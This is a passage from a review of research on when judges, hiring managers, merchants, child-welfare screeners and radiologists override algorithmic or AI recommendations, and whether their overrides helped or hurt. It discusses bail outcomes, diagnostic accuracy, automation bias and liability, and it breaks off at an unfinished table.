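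## 2018 to 2026: Overrides by judges, managers and public officials

In a laboratory experiment, researchers usually know the right answer to every question. When they study courts and companies they often don't, because the decision itself determines which outcomes they can observe. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether he comes back for his hearings and whether the police arrest him again in the meantime, but nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. Employers likewise don't learn how the applicants they turned down would have performed.

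### Which outcomes are missing

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A scoring system there adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges, then recommends releasing or detaining each defendant. The 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

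| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm recommends release | 74 (outcome known) | 10 (outcome unknown) |
| Algorithm recommends detention | 9 (outcome known) | 7 (outcome unknown) |

The ten harsh overrides in the top row could have prevented ten crimes or jailed ten harmless people, and we can't tell which from court records. Suppose 11 of the 74 defendants in the first cell miss a hearing or commit a new crime. If the judges had also released the other ten, as recommended, the failure rate among all 84 could have been anywhere from 13% (if none of the ten failed) to 25% (if all ten did). When Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst cases, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

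The nine lenient overrides do have outcomes, but these are hard to score as right or wrong. The published averages imply that about 29% of these defendants failed to appear or were arrested again, compared with about 14% of those released on the algorithm's recommendation. Counted one at a time, most lenient overrides therefore look like corrections, since around seven in ten freed someone who did neither. But a recommendation to detain means that the defendant's risk is above a threshold the system's designers chose, not that the defendant will probably offend. A judge who overrides it may agree about the risk but set a different threshold.

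### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues therefore separate how strict a judge is from how well the judge predicts. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the fair comparison is with releasing the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the designers but ranks defendants in the same order would release the same 80 people, so the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime, would also be the same. If the judge has released some different people, the difference in misconduct shows whether those choices reduced it.

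This still requires knowing how the algorithm's 80 would have behaved, including those the judge detained. The solution relies on how the court assigns cases. It runs around the clock, and defendants go to whichever judge is on duty, so judges working comparable shifts see similar defendants. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff. A judge who released every one of them would reveal the misconduct rate for the whole group. Some judges come close to this, so the researchers plot each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For the defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing, the answer is 13.8%. For all defendants, it is 14.7%.
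2. Repeat this for cutoffs that would release anywhere from just under 70% of defendants to all of them. Joining up the results gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges actually used.
3. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate. Then adjust for chance, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad through luck.

For example, if a judge releases about 84% of defendants and 16% of those released commit misconduct, the judge does about 2 points worse than the algorithm, whose misconduct rate would have been 13.8%.

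### How the judges did

On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, which makes their overrides wrongful on average, and that the other 10% did better. The same two figures appear in the version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

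They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a little under half to nearly all. A simpler pattern in the data points the same way. Strict judges had about as much misconduct among the defendants they released as lenient judges did. If judges were good at spotting the riskiest defendants, the strict ones should have had less, because they detained more people.

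The defendants whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, slightly above the estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues infer that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate. If the estimate is right, the rate per released person would fall, but because more people would be out, misconduct would rise from about 13 incidents per 100 defendants to nearly 15.

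The algorithm that outperformed most of the judges was not especially good. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, cites a survey of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at telling risky defendants from safe ones. This measure is the chance that a random defendant who goes on to commit misconduct has a higher risk score than a random one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a modern machine-learning model instead of the city's points system, the estimated share who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

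The result depends on the straight line in step 1 being roughly right. The researchers also tried a curved fit, and a version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that. In the second version, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the period was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half, which wouldn't happen if the differences between judges were just luck.

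### Hiring managers and merchants

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar problem at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings and could hire whomever they liked.

Turnover is expensive in these jobs because the median worker stays only 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training. The main outcome was therefore how long each new worker stayed. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* estimates that the test increased average tenure by about 15%.

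No one can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers instead of individual decisions. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after testing began, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test scores. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something that the test had missed.

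This is weaker evidence than the bail study, because managers weren't assigned to applicants at random. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who offered the job to a green applicant, was turned down, and then hired a yellow one would appear to have made an exception. If unattractive workplaces get turned down more often and also lose workers faster, they would produce the same pattern without any bad judgement. Hoffman and colleagues compared similar applicant pools to limit this problem, but couldn't remove it entirely. Among managers who made many exceptions, the bad ones seem to have outweighed the good ones, but this doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake.

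Kesavan and Kushwaha tested overriding at a retailer of car spare parts. Their *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) found that letting merchants override a data-driven tool significantly reduced profitability overall. Merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, but better on products whose sales were still growing.

That split makes sense if the tool learns mainly from past sales. A merchant probably can't add much to the record of a part that has sold steadily for ten years. But when demand is taking off, past sales predict it poorly, and the merchant may know why customers want the part. If this is the explanation, the retailer's merchants were right that they had private information but wrong about how many products it applied to.

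### Screeners who caught bad scores

In at least some conditions, officials are more likely to override an algorithm when it is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call screeners on a child-maltreatment hotline, who use a risk score to help decide which reports to pursue. Some of the scores they saw were incorrect estimates of the risk. Screeners followed these scores less often, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them.

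So their selectivity was above 1, which may still be below the break-even point if bad scores are rare. But they were not overriding at random, and we can't say that with confidence about most of the bail judges.

The type of error probably matters here. A wrongly displayed score can clash with the facts in front of the screener, for example by rating a family as low risk when the caller describes something alarming. The bail judges' scores correctly summarised the records, and the errors were ordinary bad luck in prediction, such as a defendant with a clean record who skipped his hearing. These errors were harder to spot because the judges had to know something that the records don't contain.

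### Private information

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge can notice things a scoring system can't, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but that fatigue and irrelevant details of a defendant's demeanour can also sway the judge. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges had little chance to observe defendants, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was a video call that generally lasted under five minutes. The report contained the algorithm's inputs plus some extra facts, such as the detailed charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from the pretrial services officer. This let the researchers see most of the information that the judges had and the algorithm didn't.

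They classed judges as weaker if there was at least a 90% chance that they did worse than the algorithm, and as stronger otherwise. This is a generous definition of "stronger", since it includes judges who were somewhat more likely than not to do worse. Misconduct was 3.5 points above the algorithm's rate in the weaker group and 1.5 points below it in the stronger group.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and time as a prosecutor didn't significantly predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this result was barely significant, and with so many characteristics tested, one could easily reach significance by chance.

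To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges mostly added inconsistency, so they did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Dawes had found decades earlier for most experts. The stronger judges did better than their model, so whatever they added to the recorded facts improved their decisions.

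Some of the specific differences are easy to understand:

- Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well.
- They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or whose reports contained warnings from the pretrial officer, although these facts did predict misconduct.
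- In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the weaker ones reported giving more weight to demographic facts, mainly race, when deciding on money bail. The stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

However, stronger judges were also more likely to attach conditions to release, such as supervision (by 13 points) or treatment for drugs and alcohol (by 9 points), while weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the stronger judges' advantage came from changing how defendants behaved rather than from better choices about whom to release. That part of their advantage would reflect good judging, but it wouldn't be evidence that they could tell when the algorithm was wrong.

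Other officials also use private information often. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, which estimated that about two thirds of advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context that the algorithm lacked. The bail results suggest some caution about this kind of figure, because all the judges had private information and most seem to have made worse decisions by using it.

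### Other goals

An override that makes predictions worse may not be a mistake if the official has a goal other than accurate prediction. Bail is a good setting for ruling this out, because the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about violence than about missed hearings, so the researchers repeated the analysis counting only missed hearings, only new arrests, and only new arrests for violence. The results were similar. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

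Judges might also want to favour certain people, whatever the law says. A judge who goes easy on young defendants, for instance, would do badly across all defendants but could still be good at ranking young ones against each other. The researchers compared judges with the algorithm separately by race, age, education and severity of the charge. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup. About a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but they tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate ones don't seem to have been trading accuracy for fairness.

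Hoffman and colleagues similarly checked whether managers who made exceptions were accepting shorter tenure in return for better work. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hired workers, and found no sign that exceptions raised it. But NBER notes that these managers' main duty was to fill vacancies. A manager who urgently needed to fill a job might reasonably hire a yellow applicant who could start at once, and neither tenure nor output per hour would reflect the benefit of filling the job sooner.

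Judges have legitimate goals at sentencing besides preventing reoffending, and these probably explain many of their departures from risk scores. Lee and colleagues summarise work by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, where judges began to receive risk scores for people convicted of felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. However, judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and the hoped-for gains in public safety didn't appear. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, but many people also consider it a reason for mercy. A judge who shortens a 19-year-old's sentence may fully accept the algorithm's prediction, in which case it would be misleading to call the decision a wrongful override.

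Racial disparities are another case where whether an override helped depends on the goal. Lee and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found a 9% gap between the rates at which reports about Black and white children were taken forward. The gap would have been 20% if the algorithm alone had decided. The overrides helped if the county wants a smaller gap, but whether they were accurate depends on what happened to the children in the cases where the screeners and the algorithm disagreed.

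Discretion doesn't reliably narrow such gaps. Alex Albright found in an earlier paper that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which increased the disparity in detention.

### Fear of blame

Judges have an obvious reason to worry more about releasing someone dangerous than about detaining someone harmless. If a person they release commits a murder, it may be in the newspapers, but nobody can prove that a person they detained would have been harmless. This lack of proof makes wrongful overrides hard for researchers to count, and it also protects the judges who make them from criticism.

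Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found good evidence that recommendations affect judges for reasons other than the information in them. Kentucky judges could already see whether each defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how risk was calculated. The recommendation told judges who had been using the ratings nothing new about any defendant, so their decisions should have stayed the same if recommendations work only by informing judges.

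Instead, decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Some of this increase came from another part of the policy, which required judges to consider the risk ratings. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases before the policy. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Such decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could already see were low risk.

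Her explanation is that following a recommendation protects judges, because if the defendant then commits a crime, part of the blame goes to whoever designed the system. This fits the results, but so do other explanations. For example, judges may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, and followed it because they thought that was their job.

If the cover explanation is right, fear of blame should make judges especially reluctant to override a recommendation to detain, because they would take the blame alone if the release went wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found something like this in judges up for re-election. They became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so the extra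 compliance didn't noticeably improve their decisions.

But in ordinary times, judges in the 2023 study overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and these lenient overrides made up nearly half of all overrides. Fear of blame can't explain them, since following the algorithm would have been safer for the judge, though it is a better explanation for the harsh overrides, where judges detained people the algorithm recommended releasing.

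Judges also made harsh overrides more often after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Angelova and colleagues found that the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The drop was mostly among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and it came from the weaker judges.

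This looks a bit like strict aversion, because the judges saw a release go wrong and then overrode more recommendations to release. However, another judge had usually made the original decision to release, and a real loss of trust in the algorithm would probably have lasted longer than a few shifts. Doubts about the algorithm also wouldn't explain why the release rate dropped by 10 points for non-white defendants but by less than 1 point for white defendants. Angelova and colleagues think the vivid case made similar crimes seem more likely, and fear of being the next judge in the news could have had the same effect.

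### Aversion or self-preference

Some officials barely respond to a score. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score, in only some cases. The score had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude that the research as a whole suggests such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

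Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment on admissions at a selective American university in 2022. Officers reading 19,545 applications saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how likely the university was to admit the applicant. The researchers had trained two models on slightly different past data, and they chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For those applicants, the chance of admission was about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

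Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But so few applicants were admitted that one point would be a relative increase of about a quarter in the chance of admission. Also, when the two scores differed, the average gap was only about two steps. So officers weren't mechanically following the score, but it may have had a modest influence. Their independence shouldn't be counted as wrongful overriding, because the university told them to use the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and there is no correct answer about whom to admit.

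These field studies generally didn't test the same advice under a human label, so they can show that overriding did harm, but not that officials were averse to algorithms. An official who ignores a risk score might equally ignore a note from a colleague. In the bail data, the closest thing to human advice is the pretrial officer's opinion. Officers suggested departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention, and judges made harsh overrides more often in those cases. But an officer who has interviewed the defendant may know things that the algorithm doesn't, so judges who listened to the officer weren't necessarily favouring people over machines.

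Strict aversion is just as hard to establish. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges used the risk scores less as time went on. The judges may have seen the scores fail, but the novelty may also have worn off, or they may have decided that the scores rarely added new information.

The bail judges did not reject the algorithm outright. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switches from release to detain, although defendants just either side of that score are much alike. Weaker judges did not override the algorithm more often than stronger ones, which suggests that aversion was not the main difference between them. In hiring, the managers who made the most exceptions did get worse results, so a general reluctance to follow the test, or too much confidence in their own interviews, could have played a larger part there.

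## 2019 to 2026: Doctors and diagnostic AI

Wrongful overrides, and AI errors that doctors let through, are easier to identify in medicine than in court. A hospital can often check a diagnosis by scanning the patient again or asking several specialists to look at the same image, but a court never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns about both relying too much on AI tools and rejecting their output.

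### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible finding, such as a cloudy patch in the lungs, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was to be present. Unless they had ruled it out, they also said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probability for each finding, or both.

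Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. To measure how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of a particular case, they had 68 of the radiologists read the same X-rays with and without it. Of these, 33 left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, so they would be less likely to remember the AI's output. The other 35 read every case first without the AI, then with it. The remaining 159 radiologists saw different patients with the AI than without it.

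The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the X-ray. On the two broad findings in the main analysis, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the AI didn't have.

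Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's output with their own opinion. They worked in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a finding is present, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale. In the model that fitted best,

$$\text{log-odds with AI} = 0.26 \times \text{evidence from AI} + 0.88 \times \text{log-odds without AI}$$

where the evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner would have a weight of 1 on both terms.

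Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 50% likely, and the AI then gives an output that is nine times as likely if the finding is present. If this is independent evidence, the estimate should rise to 90%. A radiologist with the weights above would raise it only to 64%. (These weights apply to log-odds, so they aren't comparable with the weights on advice in the experiments of Logg and colleagues.)

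It's unclear whether this underweighting is aversion. The experiment didn't test the same advice labelled as human, so it can't separate aversion to AI from the radiologists' preference for their own judgement. That preference seems to fit better, because only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate and only 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

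### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI made radiologists less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this on its own, because radiologists who moved in the right direction but not far enough would still have gained something. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to radiologists treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

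In a simple example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain disease. X-rays show a shadow in 200 of the patients, and 80 of those 200 have the disease, so a radiologist who sees a shadow estimates a 40% chance of disease. The AI detects the shadow too, along with a faint texture that the radiologist can't see. It gives a probability of 50% to the 100 patients with both the shadow and the texture, and 30% to the 100 with only the shadow. The radiologist's estimate and the AI's estimates are all correct given what each can detect.

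Now the radiologist sees a shadow and an AI estimate of 30%. The right answer is 30%, because the AI has already taken the shadow into account and the radiologist has nothing to add. But the radiologist might reason that only 10% of patients have the disease, so an estimate of 30% is evidence of disease. An estimate of 30% is about 3.9 times as likely for a patient with the disease (30 out of 100) as for one without it (70 out of 900). Multiplying the radiologist's own odds by 3.9 gives a probability of 72%, which is too high because it counts the shadow twice.

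| What the radiologist does with the AI's 30% | Final estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 40% |
| Uses it correctly | 30% |
| Treats it as independent evidence, with full weight | 72% |
| Treats it as independent evidence, with the weights from the experiment | 50% |

Underweighting the AI limits the error, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction, which can affect the patient's care. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of a finding is above one in three. The radiologist in the example shouldn't order follow-up but will, and will be more confident in doing so after seeing an AI output that should have changed the decision.

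The real radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, whereas an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones on average. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' readings by what the double-counting theory predicts.

| What treating the AI as independent would do | Share of readings | Effect of AI on average error |
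| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the estimate the right way, but no further than it should go | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Move it the right way, but possibly too far | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Move it the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these effects almost exactly cancel out, which is why the average showed no benefit.

This analysis assumes that the radiologists' reported probabilities captured everything relevant they had noticed on the X-ray, and the researchers didn't preregister their method for choosing between models. A simpler result, however, doesn't depend on the model. Extra information should never make a good reasoner worse on average, but seeing the AI's output made these radiologists worse when that output fell within some ranges.

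Radiologists differed a lot, and about 48% of them became more accurate with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined which radiologists gained. He used 15 findings from the same experiment and counted any probability above 50% as a yes. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation.

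This makes sense, because you can't know when to defer to someone else unless you know how often you are wrong. But the result is a bit fragile. It was no longer significant when Martin used a finer-grained measure of how well confidence matched accuracy, or when he looked only at the 159 radiologists who saw different patients in each condition.

### Doctors misled by wrong advice

Doctors accepted wrong computer advice well before modern AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced doctors reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

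Their own main experiment involved 47 novices, of whom 26 were medical students and the rest had up to a year of clinical experience. Each used CT scans to decide whether three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease. They had no AI advice for one patient, correct advice for another and wrong advice for the third. The researchers had made up the advice, but told participants that the AI was 90% accurate.

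The novices were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had initially leaned towards the right diagnosis, but only 24 ended up with it. So at least 12 gave up a correct diagnosis because of the AI.

Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their attitudes to the system differed widely. One said it would be stupid not to believe a system that had learned the task, while another tried not to look at its advice to avoid being distracted. Jussupow and colleagues, who also tested 21 more novices and 12 experienced radiologists, concluded that wrong diagnoses often occurred because people did not check their own reasoning or the system's. They relied on a general belief about whether they or the system was more capable instead of going back to the scan.

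Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but even experienced people sometimes follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard set of categories. With each one, they saw a suggested category that they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

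| Experience of readers | Ratings correct when suggestion was right | Ratings correct when suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They may have trusted the AI more than usual because its first suggestions were all correct. Hospitals would also probably soon stop using a product that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases.

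Very experienced readers did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries in brain scans. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as harmless variations in the shape of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as completely unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. There were only about three readers at each level, so this isn't good evidence that experts are immune. But they may find it easier to dismiss a false alarm if they have seen the same harmless variation many times.

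In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while a fairly similar number deferred to it, saying they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. The AI's agreement can therefore make a doctor surer of a diagnosis without the doctor looking at the image again.

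AI can also lead doctors to spend less time examining images. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13 when readers had AI support. They raised fewer false alarms (specificity rose by 28%) but missed more cancers (sensitivity fell by 7%). The sample contained far more cancers than normal screening does. In normal screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, the drop in false alarms would affect many more women than the extra missed cancers, though a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

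### The same advice from a human

Unlike the experiments above, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors treat advice from an AI differently from advice from a colleague. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients, with accurate advice for six and inaccurate advice for two. All the advice came from human experts, but half of the doctors read that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

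Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label. This effect was about half as large as the effect of the advice being wrong. The other doctors didn't rate the advice with the AI label significantly lower, and the label didn't significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group. So the radiologists showed aversion in the loose sense, but only in how they rated the advice.

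Gaube and colleagues also reported that 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate, while another 28% never did. Each person received inaccurate advice only twice, so chance could have produced this split even if the radiologists were all equally critical of the advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting it each time, about a quarter would resist it both times and a quarter would never resist it, which is close to the reported figures. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were wrong neither time, which is also close to what chance would produce if each of them had a 38% chance of resisting.

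### Flags for blood clots

Doctors in experiments know that no patient depends on their answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system as they interpreted 117,063 real scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and showed an orange alert.

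Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year after the system arrived and 12% by the second. If seeing the AI err had made them averse to it, you'd expect them to reject more over time. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The software also became better integrated with their other tools during the study, which could have made them more willing to use it.

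Whether 12% is too high or too low depends on how many of the AI's flags were false alarms. Suppose 150 of 1,000 scans show a clot and the AI detects 88% of those 150, the average for such systems in an earlier meta-analysis.

| Share of clot-free scans that the AI correctly clears | AI flags | False alarms among the flags | Missed clots among the scans it clears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86% (average in the meta-analysis) | 251 | 47% | 2.4% |
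| 98% | 149 | 11% | 2.1% |

Rejecting 12% of flags would be about right for the more accurate system, but for the less accurate one it would mean accepting most of the false alarms. Even a perfect radiologist would disagree with a far larger share of positive results than of negative ones, so the gap between 84% and 97% isn't evidence of bias against positive results.

Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they were presumably not typical, but their scans provide a partial check. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't detected, radiologist and AI both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots.

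Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who moved their cursor over only 8% of the alerts agreed with 81% of positive results, as did those who moved it over 45%. Those in between agreed with 91%. The first group may have been ignoring the alerts, while the second was probably checking them more carefully, a difference that override rates alone would not show.

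### Alerts that doctors ignore

Override rates are even harder to interpret for the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. In some studies, clinicians override up to 96% of these alerts. A diagnostic classifier gives an output for every patient, but an alert appears only when the software detects a problem. The override rate therefore leaves out all the prescriptions that the doctor and the software agreed were fine.

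Suppose 10 out of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. The software flags 9 of them, but it also flags 10% of the 990 safe ones, so 99 of its 108 alerts are false alarms. A doctor who overrides only the false alarms has an override rate of 92% and makes no mistakes. A doctor who overrides 99 alerts at random has the same override rate but will dismiss about 8 of the 9 correct alerts.

Alert fatigue, where doctors pay less attention to alerts after seeing many of them, pushes people from the first kind of overriding towards the second. It's easy to confuse with strict aversion, since most of the alerts that wear doctors down are also errors. But a doctor with alert fatigue may still think the software is good at spotting dangerous prescriptions, and just no longer have the time or patience to find out which alerts matter. Removing half the false alarms would help with fatigue even if the doctor's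 opinion of the software stayed the same.

Wang and Baiocchi point out that growing alert fatigue distorts the results of a common type of trial, in which researchers randomly choose, for each patient, whether the doctor sees the software's advice. If alerts appear for only half of the patients, each doctor sees half as many as in normal use and is less tired of them. The trial can then overstate how useful the alerts will be once the hospital turns them on for everyone. The results are also misleading if doctors gradually become too trusting or get better at telling good advice from bad.

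### Liability

A doctor might override an AI, or follow it, to avoid a lawsuit. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether liability could explain their results. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, whereas fear of liability might have made them willing only to raise their estimates. They also knew that the X-rays came from past patients, so they couldn't have been liable for a mistake, yet they still gave the AI too little weight. Radiologists can evidently underweight an AI's advice without a real threat of being sued, though those in the study may have brought cautious habits from work.

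Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, shows in theory how liability could matter. In his model, a doctor can either quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis, which is right 90% of the time, or make a more careful one, which is right 95% of the time but takes more effort. The doctor pays some share of the cost of any error. Working independently is worthwhile for the doctor if that share is more than

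$$\frac{\text{cost of extra effort}}{\text{cost of an error} \times \text{gain in accuracy}} = \frac{60}{2{,}000 \times 0.05} = 60\%.$$

If errors cost twice as much, the threshold falls to 30%.

If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, this kind of liability gives the doctor no reason to override it, since following the AI takes less effort and leads to fewer errors to pay for. Liability encourages wrongful overrides only if the penalty depends on where the error came from. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%. Ignoring effort, a doctor who only wants to minimise expected penalties will reject the AI if the penalty for an error is more than twice as large after following the AI as after using their own judgement. If courts instead penalised errors more heavily when doctors had overridden the AI, doctors might accept outputs that they had good reason to think were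 wrong.

### Whether the same doctors make both mistakes

The experiments that included wrong advice show how often doctors overrode correct advice, as well as how often they accepted wrong advice, which gets more attention. The table shows both kinds of error for the experiments by Jussupow and colleagues (the novices), Gaube and colleagues (chest X-rays) and Dratsch and colleagues (mammograms). The chest X-ray figures are estimates from published summary results. The last column shows how accurate an AI would have to be for doctors with these error rates to do better by accepting all its advice.

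| Doctors | Wrong after correct advice | Wrong after wrong advice | Accepting everything is better if AI accuracy is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
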